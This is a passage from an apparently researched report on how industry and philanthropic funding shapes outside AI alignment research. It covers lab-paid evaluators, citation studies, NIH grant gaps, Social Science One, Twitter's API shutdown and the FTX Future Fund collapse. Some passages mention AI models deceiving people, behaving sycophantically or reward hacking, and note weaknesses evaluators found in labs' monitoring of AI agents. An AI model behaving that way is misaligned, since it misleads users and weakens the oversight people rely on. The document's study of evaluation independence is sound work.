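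Goodfire has a different kind of tie to OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Goodfire is evidently not desperate to please OpenAI if it refused that much money. Still, its owners might reconsider, and a damaging public report could hurt the negotiations.

Anthropic is paying its own evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's October announcement says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but the jobs of the team doing the evaluations might. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*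 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

### What an evaluator could publish after losing access

The OpenAI pilots are scheduled to end soon. Transluce has six weeks from early December, so its access should end in mid-January 2027. Apollo's team of six has four months. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not finalized the details. OpenAI could therefore end the relationship in January by not agreeing to the next stage, much as it never held a second round of Superalignment grants.

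Transluce's announcement suggests that if OpenAI ended a pilot early, Transluce could still publish what it had learned about released models, with editorial control, and tell the public which requests OpenAI had refused. It could not publish results on the internal-only model. The announcement does not say whether Transluce's staff could keep their notes, or whether OpenAI must give notice before withdrawing access.

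Apollo would probably find this harder. It could not easily confirm an employee's account without OpenAI's records, and OpenAI would have little reason to formally confirm it after a quarrel. Apollo could still publicly explain the limits of its work, which might embarrass OpenAI into being reasonable but wouldn't replace the missing evidence.

METR's position at Anthropic is formally stronger, because Anthropic cannot veto a report. But a promise not to block publication doesn't oblige a company to keep giving evaluators access. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could presumably publish conclusions it had already reached, after any redactions, but it couldn't check whether Anthropic had fixed the problems or whether the next model had the same ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to use independent evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A company could replace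 one evaluator with a more agreeable one and still say it was keeping such a pledge.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has so far punished METR for finding faults. METR reported several weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents in March 2026, and Anthropic gave it wider access in October. OpenAI agreed to a new assessment less than a month after METR reported weaknesses in its monitoring, and has provisionally agreed to another test of its monitors. This is encouraging, but companies ask for such tests because they want to find weaknesses, so these results were less unwelcome than METR's finding about Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published that finding on November 5, and it is too early to know whether it will affect the next agreement.

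The labs' turn towards safety has widened what outsiders can study. Evaluators, who often used to see only a finished model shortly before its release, can now examine training records, internal monitoring and some unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic offered this access within a few months of the Hugging Face attack, and they could withdraw much of it just as quickly.

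## What large samples of papers show about company funding

The disputes over FrontierMath and OpenAI's dismissals are detailed evidence about a few cases. Studies of hundreds or thousands of papers can show whether company funding is associated with broader differences in what researchers study and how much attention they get. None of these studies is limited to alignment research, and none includes a company sponsor changing its priorities. They are most useful for judging how much companies shape a field while they are still funding it.

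### Company-funded papers and their citations

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) examined about 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences and sorted them by the funders named in their acknowledgements. The share with company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year in the data. Between 2018 and 2022, public and nonprofit funders supported about half of all papers, and companies supported a tenth.

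| Source of funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

The median company-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the median paper with public or nonprofit money. Gnewuch and colleagues also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, against 4% and 2% for the other groups. The medians are a fairer guide, because these percentages are each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers, which exaggerates the gap. The h5-index for publicly funded papers was 893, meaning that 893 of them had at least 893 citations each. A publicly funded paper therefore needed 893 citations to count as high-impact, while a company-funded paper needed only 570.

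Funding also explains very little of the variation in citations between papers. Gnewuch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and interpret it as 13.3% of the variance. But the share of variance is the square of the correlation, so it is under 2%.

Gnewuch and colleagues' other two conclusions are weaker. Company-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than the average for the three groups, which the researchers call insularity, but the other two groups were even more insular. Company-funded papers also cited slightly newer work. Their references were 4.8 years old on average, compared with 4.9 for publicly funded papers and just over 5 for unfunded ones.

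The data end before the labs began most of their programmes for outside alignment researchers. Each paper falls into only one group, although some, like Li and Arora's, credit both a company and a public agency. Acknowledgements sections may also leave out free computing or model access, which can matter more to an AI researcher than cash.

Bosten and Kleinberg measured company involvement by authors' employers. Of the 58,687 language-technology papers they collected from 2000 to 2024, 27.65% had at least one author with a company affiliation, and under 3% had only company authors. The share with at least one company author peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Over the whole period, it was 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's top conferences, and 18% at workshops. Company papers may be better, or top conferences may prefer them, and Bosten and Kleinberg don't claim to know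 which.

Bosten and Kleinberg count company ties, which don't necessarily make a paper biased, but they find far more company involvement than acknowledgements show. Gnewuch and colleagues found company funding in 11% of language-technology papers from 2018 to 2022, while company authors appeared on more than a quarter of the papers in Bosten and Kleinberg's sample in most of those years. Even the higher figure leaves out some people who depend on a lab, since a Superalignment grantee with no OpenAI coauthor would count as purely academic.

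The association that runs these conferences did not require a conflict-of-interest statement. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a checkbox at submission, which would be easy to do and would make many more ties visible.

### The topics that companies' own researchers choose

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares papers on generative AI from five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with papers from six American universities, all dated between January 2020 and March 2025. Strauss and colleagues used AI models to find 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by topic. Sorting by topic can show whether companies favour particular subjects, which citation counts can't. They then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

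The companies' most influential safety research was on alignment and on testing models before release. Universities did much more on ethics and bias. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of university papers.

That gap is small, and the detailed counts in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* are mixed. Universities published more than twice as many papers as companies overall, but their lead on misinformation was much larger, at 53 papers to 8. On accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, universities published 28 papers and companies published 24, so the topic made up about twice as large a share of the companies' output. Companies may be willing to study a harm that also makes their product worse.

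The categories also overlap, because the search terms for "behavioral" harms in use include sycophancy (a model telling people what they want to hear) and reward hacking (a model gaming the measure it is trained on), which are standard subjects in alignment research. The citation totals depend heavily on a few papers. The data exclude one OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had roughly 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for all of OpenAI's other work.

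Strauss and colleagues studied the companies' employees, not the outsiders the companies fund. If labs sponsor the subjects their own staff work on, alignment researchers should find company money easier to get than people who study addictive chatbots. But "alignment" covers both theories about superhuman systems and tests of the next product, so a lab could move its money from the theories to the tests, as OpenAI's leaders seemed to do in 2024, without changing these figures.

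### How companies could influence research without interfering

A company can shape a field without censoring anyone. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. The Abdallas said they could not prove that the companies intended to influence academics, but argued that the incentives distort research either way. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how such distortion could happen, mostly with examples from social media.

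One way a company can affect research is by controlling the data. Meta took almost two years to deliver data it had promised to a group of outside researchers. After several papers had come out, researchers discovered that the data lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. There is no sign that Meta did this on purpose, but the researchers had no other source to check the data against. Nobody has measured how often such problems change a field's conclusions.

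Companies can also influence research by choosing whom to fund, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial selection". In their example from heart medicine, drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to show that certain drugs were safe and effective. Those scientists could be entirely honest, but their careers still advanced faster than those of colleagues who used other methods. An AI lab could have the same effect by renewing grants for people who improve its current training methods but not for people who think those methods will fail.

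Companies can also influence how researchers frame a question. Coca-Cola funded research on the link between inactivity and obesity, which is real but draws attention away from sugar. Companies could also influence which results count as significant. In one study of well-being, Meta's researchers counted a benefit as significant if the p-value, the chance of seeing such a result when there is no effect, was below 0.1. A later collaboration on the 2020 US election corrected for the number of outcomes it tested, which raised the p-value for one possible effect on voting from 0.015 to 0.076. The collaboration treated this result as not significant, although it would have met the earlier study's threshold. Different teams did the two studies and the correction is good practice, so the comparison illustrates what a company could do but doesn't prove that Meta did it.

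Some of these mechanisms leave evidence that outsiders can count. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records to find which authors had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or collaborated with their staff within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover.

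They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% disclosed any. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had at least one. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration, partly because most authors had no company ties.

The 49% figure is broad, since it includes a Google collaborator who writes about Facebook. It may also be too low, because most of the company funding listed on journal editors' CVs did not appear in public records. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with company ties, but they extrapolated from only 82 reviewers who agreed to be named.

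Poor disclosure also occurs outside social media research. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point to an article on AI regulation in which five of 17 authors did not list their company affiliations. A note later added to the article disclosed that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name the companies.

The social media study also found that company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This fits the theory that companies prefer studies of users to studies of products. But ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, where the companies have a lot to lose. Ties may still affect which questions researchers ask about mental health, but the study did not test this.

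Studies have now measured disclosure, how concentrated company ties are, and broad differences in topic. The evidence that companies control data or influence a study's design is limited to individual examples, and no one has measured whether companies choose researchers for their opinions.

### Compute, access and attention

Company money also buys things researchers need, which could explain the citation results without any bias. Despite their criticisms, Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want to end collaboration, because it can give academics data they couldn't otherwise get and turn their ideas into products.

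Computing power is the most obvious benefit of company funding. For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 5,889 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 lead authors. Papers from institutions with more processing power tended to get more citations. Citations were more strongly related to the total speed of the hardware than to the number of GPUs, the chips that run most AI experiments.

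But most of these projects were small. The median paper used four GPUs, which many universities can afford. Among the papers that identified their type of funder, about 85% had government money and 29% had company money. So extra computing power can't be the only reason company-funded papers get more citations, although it probably matters a lot for very large experiments. The evidence is patchy, since only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used. Institutions with powerful computers also tend to have well-known researchers, who would attract citations anyway.

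Access to a lab's unreleased models is a stronger argument for working with that lab, but none of the citation studies measures it separately.

Company-linked papers in the social media study received about twice as much attention as the others, including in policy documents and the news. Company publicity or the fame of the researchers companies support might explain this. But company support evidently doesn't guarantee academic interest. Papers on misinformation, where company ties were most common, received half as many citations each as papers on how platforms work, where ties were rare.

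Extra citations should still help a researcher find another funder if a lab loses interest. They are less reassuring about independence, because if companies do favour certain views, those views will also reach more people.

### Separating selection from influence

These studies are hard to interpret mainly because companies choose whom to support. Suppose 40 out of 100 researchers work on a topic that a lab likes, and the lab funds 20 people, 16 of whom already work on it. Then 80% of the funded researchers study the topic, compared with 30% of the rest, even though nobody has changed topic.

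Surveys also leave cause and effect unclear. *Scientist's Industry Engagement and the Research Agenda* (Blandinières and Pellens, 2021) found that German scientists who engaged more with industry were more likely to weigh commercial considerations when choosing a topic. Working with companies may have caused this, or scientists who were already commercially minded may have sought out companies.

The distinction matters when a sponsor's priorities shift. If money changes what people study, grantees will tend to follow the lab to its next interest, and the old topic will lose researchers who could have continued. The main threat in that case is to independence. If the lab merely selects people who agree with it, its old grantees will probably want to carry on but will have to find another funder, so the main threat is to the continuity of their work.

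A lottery among equally good applicants would separate the effect of funding from researchers' existing interests, because winners and losers would start with similar interests. Comparing the same people before and after they receive money, as Bosten and Kleinberg suggest for researchers who join a company, is easier but less conclusive, because somebody may apply to a lab after already deciding to change topic. The comparison is more convincing if it also includes similar people who were not funded for reasons unrelated to their work.

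*How Does Industry Shape Academic Science?* (Xia, 2024) uses publications from 1990 to 2020 to compare university scientists who already worked in counties where a large company chose to build a new plant with similar scientists in counties that narrowly lost. The counties come from a regular feature in *Site Selection* magazine that reports the winner and the runners-up. The companies chose a location, not individual scientists, so the scientists' existing interests are a much less likely explanation for any later difference.

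Scientists near the new plants later published 19.7% more papers relevant to the company than scientists in the losing counties did. Their total output did not change, and their citations rose slightly. The shift began soon after the announcement, typically about two years before the plant opened, and it remained when Xia excluded everyone who had received the company's money or worked with its staff. Xia attributes the shift to scientists hoping for funding or collaboration later.

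This is fairly strong evidence that companies can change what academics study, not just select people who agree with them. It also suggests that counting grantees understates a company's influence, since a well-publicized AI safety programme might redirect many people who never receive a grant. However, Xia studied many fields and industries, not AI in particular, and a new plant may change a county in other ways. Xia also studied what happens when companies arrive, and scientists might not return to their old topics if a company left.

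Few studies establish a causal link between funding and the direction of research, and most of those few concern health, according to *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, a study of US energy grants.

The clearest study of a funder changing course involves a government. In February 2025, US federal agencies began enforcing lists of unwelcome words in grant applications, including "diversity" and "climate change". In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) examined 14,412 economics working papers from 2020 to 2025. They compared economists at universities that relied heavily on the National Science Foundation, a major public funder, with those at universities that relied on it less.

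After the lists appeared, papers from the more reliant universities became 7.5 percentage points less likely, relative to the others, to use a listed word in connection with gender, race or the environment. Rohner and colleagues also found the drop when they compared each author's papers with that author's earlier ones. Papers that acknowledged the foundation's money did not account for the drop, so economists seem to have been protecting their chances of future funding. Since research takes years, some may have reworded or held back papers instead of changing subject, although a check of the full texts suggests that the change went beyond the abstracts.

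A government that openly threatens grants is much more intimidating than an AI lab that quietly closes a programme, so a lab's effect on researchers could be far smaller. But the same method would work for a lab, by comparing researchers who relied heavily on it with those who had other funders, before and after it changed its priorities.

Existing studies of companies touch only briefly on what happens to outside researchers when a sponsor changes its priorities. Gnewuch and colleagues found that the share of company-funded papers fell after 2020, but they did not follow the researchers who lost support, and they suspect that companies moved some of their publishing away from conferences. Strauss and colleagues describe OpenAI's own research moving away from problems in deployed products, but they do not examine what happened to outside researchers. The Superalignment grants had only 50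 recipients, so a study of them could easily miss all but a very large effect.

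## What happens to research groups when money or access stops

Medical research offers much larger samples. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) renews some grants on time and others months late, partly for reasons unrelated to the quality of the science, such as government shutdowns. Economists can therefore compare groups whose funding lapsed with similar groups whose funding continued. Nobody has yet done this for the outside projects that AI labs sponsor.

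### A late grant, with and without a second one

Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, studied the R01, a grant that usually lasts four or five years and that biomedical scientists generally need to run their own group. Tham looked only at grants that the NIH eventually renewed, and counted a group as interrupted if the new money started more than 30 days after the old grant expired. A little over 20% of the renewals were that late, and the longest gap was more than 300 days.

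Tham compared the change in spending in interrupted groups with the change over the same months in groups whose renewals came on time. Groups usually spend less as a grant nears its end, so looking only at the interrupted groups would overstate the effect of the delay. If spending fell by $12,000 a month in the interrupted groups and by $2,000 in the others, for example, the delay would account for $10,000 of the drop.

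Among groups with only one R01, those whose funding was interrupted began to spend less than the others about three months before the old grant expired, probably because groups with a secure renewal had begun to spend it early. At the lowest point, the interrupted groups were spending 96% less. They caught up about nine months after the grant expired. Groups with several grants kept their total spending steady.

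In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) then used tax and census records to find out what happened to people in groups like these.

| Effect of a late renewal | Groups with one R01 | Groups with several |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, from 3 months before expiry to 12 months after | 52% lower | Stable |
| Staff on the group's NIH payroll in the month after expiry | 87% fewer | 22% fewer |
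| Chance that a member no longer works in the US | 3 percentage points higher | No change |
| Earnings of members who still work in the US | 20% lower | No change |

The spending figures come from a fairly small sample of interrupted groups, 72 with one R01 and 165 with several. They also leave out money from the universities, so some people who disappeared from the NIH payroll may have kept their jobs. A university administrator told Tham that it was easier to get emergency money for live animals than for staff.

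This is the best available evidence that a second grant protects a research group, but the groups in the right-hand column had several grants from the same funder, the NIH. They were probably safe because those grants did not all expire at once. Two overlapping grants from one AI lab would similarly protect an alignment researcher against a late payment, but the researcher could lose both renewals if the lab closed its programme. A second grant from a different funder therefore gives more protection.

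### The people who leave

Most of the harm fell on junior researchers. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in single-grant groups became 6.1 percentage points more likely to have no job in the US, an increase of about 60%. Tham and colleagues found no such effect for faculty, who tend to have long contracts with their university. About half of all those who stopped working in the US seem to have left the country, and most of them published less afterwards.

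Funding delays of more than 90 days did no more damage than delays of one to three months. People have to decide whether to look for another job before they know how long the gap will be. One group leader told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had started a new job before the money arrived.

Yet in a larger sample of about 22,000 renewals, Tham found no detectable effect of late money on how many papers a group leader published, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. Scientists can write up old results while they wait, and universities may cover some of the gap. A professor can also replace a student who leaves and publish at the same rate. Counting papers by established researchers may therefore miss much of the harm, including any harm to students who relied on the Superalignment grants.

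Some of these results should apply to alignment research better than others. The median group with one R01 had four employees and spent $17,100 a month on direct costs, or about $205,000 a year. An average Superalignment award would have provided roughly that much in total. A fellow on a lab's programme usually has no staff to lay off, but is in much the same position as the postdoctoral researchers in the NIH groups, with a temporary post and no university contract to fall back on.

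Alignment researchers who lose a grant probably won't see the same fall in earnings. AI companies are keen to hire people with their skills, as Anthropic's recruitment of its own fellows suggests, so they may well earn more afterwards, though the outside project would still end.

In another respect, the NIH figures are too optimistic, because the sample includes only groups that passed peer review again and eventually got their money. Only about 20% of renewal applications succeed in a given year. Groups that lost their grant for good would be a better comparison for researchers whose sponsor closes a programme.

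NIH grants have been delayed again. Powers Health's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* (2026) reported in April that one NIH institute might leave as much as $500 million unspent because it had too few staff to process grants. A government spokesperson partly blamed an earlier shutdown and said grant timing had returned to normal. Michael Lauer, who used to run the NIH's outside grants, said scientists were losing time to rewriting applications. A funder with plenty of money can evidently still fail its grantees if the people who ran the programme have left, and an AI lab faces the same risk after a reorganization.

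### When a funder cuts a whole field

When a lab loses interest in a subject, it withdraws from everyone who studies it, so government budget cuts are a closer parallel than a late renewal, which affects one group at a time. In 2004, the US government cut the budget of DARPA, its military research agency, for computer science at universities from $214 million to $123 million, partly because companies were already paying for more university research.

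In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) examined whether company money replaces public money. They found 61 narrow federal programmes, such as those for heart disease or farming research, whose funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered. They followed about 1,300 people at 22 American universities who had relied on one of these programmes for more than half their grant money, and compared them with about 16,700 people in fields that had no such cut.

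Researchers in the fields with cuts published about 15% fewer papers. The lost papers were mostly basic research, highly cited work and articles in leading journals. Researchers also became about 80% less likely to found a high-technology company and roughly twice as likely to be named on a patent. Both were rare to begin with, at about 2.3 per 1,000 researchers a year, so the patent increase amounts to two or three more inventors per 1,000. The extra patents received fewer citations than usual and were useful in fewer other fields.

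Private funding rose by 29% in fields that received any. But private sources supplied only about 13% of research money across the whole sample, so a 29% increase would add less than 4% to a typical budget. Researchers' total funding fell by 14%.

The new sponsors also set different terms. Federal grants generally come with no contract over the results, whereas the company agreements that Babina and colleagues collected give the sponsor broad rights to intellectual property. When a private organization owned a patent from this research, it had also funded the work in over 40% of cases, compared with 1.6% if patents and funders were matched at random. Babina and colleagues argue that a shortage of money alone would not have increased patenting, so the change of sponsor must matter too. Their argument is persuasive for patents, but the fall in publications is harder to interpret, because researchers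 with 14% less money would probably publish less whoever their sponsors were.

Alignment researchers rarely patent anything, so the equivalent risk for them is a new sponsor with stricter rules on publication. A researcher who replaced a Superalignment grant with credits from Thinking Machines Lab would keep ownership of the work but would need written approval for many papers. Babina and colleagues found that sudden increases in federal money had roughly the opposite effects to cuts, although the estimates were less precise, so a researcher who moved from a lab's grant to a government one might publish more freely.

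The evidence on careers is less consistent. An earlier version of Babina and colleagues' study, *The Color of Money*, found that people with a larger share of federal funding were more likely to stay in universities and less likely to join an established company. The published version found no consistent effect on jobs at established companies. This research is therefore not a sound basis for concluding that losing public money pushes academics into industry.

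The effects all appeared among researchers who had not won a new award shortly before the cut. Those with fresh grants could wait for the budget to recover, much as OpenAI's grantees kept their awards after the Superalignment team closed. But alignment grants are so short that few researchers ever have enough time left on one to wait out a cut. If grants last five years and start at different times, about a fifth of grantees are in their final year when a cut comes, compared with all of them if grants last one year.

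The programmes' budgets recovered in less than three years, but the individual researchers' funding stayed lower for longer. OpenAI's return to funding outside research in 2026 may likewise have come too late for researchers who had already changed subject.

These comparisons are limited because the publication data cover only biomedical journals, and federal agencies supplied about 80% of the research money in the sample, a far larger share than any one lab supplies to alignment research. If a lab left, a researcher with several funders would lose less than these scientists did.

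### Social Science One: full grants without the data

Many outside projects need access as well as money. The Social Science One partnership was meant to let academics use Facebook's data to study the platform's effect on elections and democracy. In an unusually careful design, eight foundations supplied the grants, and the Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit, organized the peer review. Facebook therefore didn't pay the researchers, but they still depended on it for the data.

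When the programme opened in July 2018, Facebook had promised a large set of records on the web links its users shared. By August 2019, 83 scholars had won grants but could use only part of the data they had been told to expect. *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019) reports that the foundations wrote that the missing data had made some of the approved research impossible to complete. They gave Facebook until September 30 to deliver the rest, and recommended winding down the project if it missed the deadline.

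The council paid the existing grantees' grants in full and promised not to ask for anything back, whatever happened to the data. Researchers approved more recently could still have their money if Facebook missed the deadline, provided they could do the work with the data already available. Social Science One and Facebook promised in a joint statement that current researchers would keep their access.

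Facebook released another dataset that September, but the foundations decided not to extend their support. The Hewlett Foundation, one of the eight, said technical and legal difficulties had kept researchers from getting as broad a range of data as everyone had hoped. The original project was due to finish by the end of 2019, but Hewlett expected most or all of the scholars with accepted proposals to receive their grants.

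On December 11, the partnership's two chairs and its European advisers published a statement through Social Science One that called the situation "untenable". They said the reduced dataset scholars had received was of extremely limited scientific value. They praised the Facebook data scientists who had tried to help, and asked the company to commit "at the highest level of the organization". Like the Superalignment team, the project seems to have had sincere supporters inside the company who could not get it enough resources.

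Facebook never announced a change of priorities, and the legal problems may have been real. The partnership began in the year of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had misused data on millions of Facebook users, so the company had good reason to be nervous about sharing more. It made little difference to grantees whether Facebook was unable or unwilling to deliver the data.

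Facebook eventually delivered the dataset, but half of it was missing because of production errors, according to *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025). In their December statement, the advisers had already asked for independent auditors to check the platforms' data.

The case is a real version of the invented team that had money left but no model to test. Separating the funder from the company protected the grants but not the research. Alignment projects avoid some of Facebook's difficulties because access to a model doesn't usually expose millions of people's private lives. Studies of how people use a model are an exception, since they need records of conversations. The council's rule for recently approved researchers would also suit alignment grants. A funder could ask applicants at the start what they could still finish if they never got access to the promised model.

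### The end of free Twitter data

Twitter's decision in 2023 was much more sudden. For years it had given academics free access to about 10 million posts a month through an API, a channel that lets one program request data from another. In February, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it told researchers that the free service would end. A former employee told Reuters that the company urgently needed to raise revenue and cut costs (Dang, 2023). If that was the reason, the company wasn't reacting to the academics' findings.

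Twitter's new prices for data ranged from $100 to $42,000 a month, and were higher for the largest customers. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group that defends outside research on technology companies, protested in a letter that Nieman Lab published. Twitter had previously sold researchers a 10% sample of all posts at a low price. The coalition said the most expensive new plan offered 80% less data for about 400 times the price.

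That September, the coalition surveyed 167 researchers at Reuters' request. They reported on 151 projects:

| State of the project | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | 30 | 20% |
| Stalled | 47 | 31% |
| Moved to another platform | 27 | 18% |
| Continuing | 47 | 31% |

Even some of the continuing projects would struggle to collect new data. The stalled projects included a study of child safety. Musk himself had cited Botometer, an Indiana University tool for detecting automated accounts. A member of the survey team told Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) that the tool was now "effectively defunct".

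The survey probably overstates the average damage. The coalition emailed its own members and several academic mailing lists, and people who had lost a project had more reason to reply. The survey also had no comparison group, so some of the projects might have stalled anyway. But most respondents who had cancelled or paused a study named the API change as the reason. Half of the projects were cancelled or stalled within seven months, which is a large loss even after a generous allowance for bias.

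Many researchers also became afraid of the company. In July 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had criticized it for failing to control hateful posts. In the survey, 104 of the 167 researchers said they worried about legal action over their findings or their use of data. One researcher studying how users discussed rape moved the project to another platform, partly because of the legal risk. A company can thus weaken the independence of researchers who still have access, even those it has never threatened.

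The effect on published papers took longer to appear. *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Alterman and colleagues, 2024) called the new price "an essential death knell for researcher use". A later version of the paper counted 33,306 studies that used Twitter data between 2006 and 2024. The number grew by about 25% a year until 2022, stagnated in 2023 and fell by 13% in 2024. Some of the fall may have come from researchers who lost interest in the platform. Authors can publish from old data for a year or two, so anyone who counts alignment papers soon after a lab withdraws a model is likely to conclude that little has changed.

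### Where researchers went instead

Reddit was the most popular alternative in the survey, followed by TikTok and YouTube. Researchers who moved from one company to another still needed a company's permission. Reddit also restricted its free access, and TikTok required academics to submit their projects to the company. Facebook had offered some Social Science One scholars CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, but closed that too in 2024.

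Open-weight models are a better alternative for alignment researchers, because a company can't take back a copy that somebody has already downloaded. The Harvard group that built the dashboard used one, so it could have continued its work no matter what OpenAI did. Li and Arora's theory needed no commercial model. However, an open-weight model is a poor substitute when the question is about one company's product, just as Reddit posts can't show how false stories spread on Twitter. Apollo, for example, could not use one to find out whether OpenAI's training had made a model deceptive.

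Social media researchers have also tried to work without the companies' cooperation. Some collect posts automatically from the websites, which can break the platforms' rules and expose the researchers to lawsuits. Others ask volunteers to donate their own data. Volunteers could also donate their chatbot conversations, which would show how the model behaves in ordinary use but not how the company trained it.

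The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data, but the companies still decide who qualifies. Mimizuka and colleagues received 180 responses to a survey about this system and interviewed 19 researchers. Most of those who had applied were still waiting for an answer or had been turned down. For X, 15 respondents said they had not applied because of problems with the application process, and only four already had the data. Interviewees who got access often found the tools clumsy or the data unsuitable. A law that gave alignment researchers access to models could fail in the same way unless it set deadlines and let someone other than the lab decide who qualifies.

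In a 2025 report that the coalition announced in *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research*, 85% of these researchers named funding as their most significant challenge, more than the 60% who said they faced barriers to essential data. The coalition argues that philanthropic and public funding for this work is far too small to compete with industry spending.

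## When philanthropic funders fail or change course

Alignment researchers who don't want to depend on a lab usually turn to philanthropy. A foundation has no product to protect and no model to withdraw, but it can still change its priorities or run out of money. In November 2022, one of the newest and most generous foundations ran out within days.

### What the FTX Future Fund had promised

The Future Fund opened in February 2022. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a jury later convicted of fraud. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By mid-June, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Fortune (2022) reports that it had awarded $160 million by September 1.

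AI accounted for 76 of the 262 awards and about $20 million, or 15% of the money. If that share held through the summer, the total for AI was around $24 million by September. The awards varied widely in size. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for research on AI safety, while Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators.

The fund's staff were most enthusiastic about regranting. They gave more than 100 outsiders budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars, and usually approved or rejected each proposed grant within 72 hours. These outsiders chose 60 of the 76 AI projects. The staff wanted to find projects they would never have heard of otherwise, and they thought most of the regranted projects fit that description. Many grantees were therefore probably unknown to every other funder.

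On November 11, FTX filed for bankruptcy and the Future Fund's whole team resigned. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, the team warned that the fund was unlikely to honour its commitments. At least 20 researchers at leading universities had awards of more than $100,000 each.

The fund published its awards, but there is no public total for what it paid out, so the unpaid share could be anything from a few late instalments to a large part of the $160 million. Grantees with staged payments were the most exposed. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, had a grant from Building a Stronger Future, another of Bankman-Fried's philanthropic ventures, with instalments due in April 2023 and April 2024. Fortune reports that both were put on hold and that ProPublica's leaders promised staff they would continue the work with other money, which an independent alignment researcher would seldom have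 had.

### The threat to money already paid

Grantees who had been paid in full worried instead about clawback. A bankrupt company's estate, which gathers whatever is left for the creditors, can sometimes recover payments the company made earlier. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, who posts online as Molly, explained the rules in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022).

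The estate could most easily challenge payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, or since about August 11. It could also challenge payments up to two years old by alleging that FTX had moved the money to hinder its creditors, even if the recipient had done nothing wrong. The Future Fund was less than nine months old, so every grant it had paid fell within the longer period. People still waiting for money under a binding agreement could file a claim as unsecured creditors, but they might receive nothing.

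Molly expected the estate to ask recent recipients for some or all of their money back. Commenters on her post disagreed about whether such demands would succeed. One had heard from lawyers that they were very unlikely to work against Future Fund grantees, and another pointed out that a letter demanding repayment costs almost nothing to send. Whatever the odds, the uncertainty harmed people living on grants, who had to choose between spending the money on rent and risking a debt, or setting it aside and stopping work.

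Larger organizations settled with the estate. Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that its British and American charities, which hosted several effective altruism projects, had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, had already spent its FTX money or committed it in contracts, much of it for a building renovation. By its own account, it ran out of money in early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. It asked its two biggest funders for money to return to FTX's creditors, and one, Open Philanthropy, declined.

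The FTX estate might pursue even small grants. Molly's *FTX examiner report* notes that the estate used a second, smaller law firm for small-value claims. For most people, the risk ended in November 2024, when the deadline for suing grantees passed, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. Anyone who had signed an agreement to extend the deadline was still at risk, and a grantee in New Zealand replied that the limit there was six years. Another commenter had by then given an entire small grant to charity.

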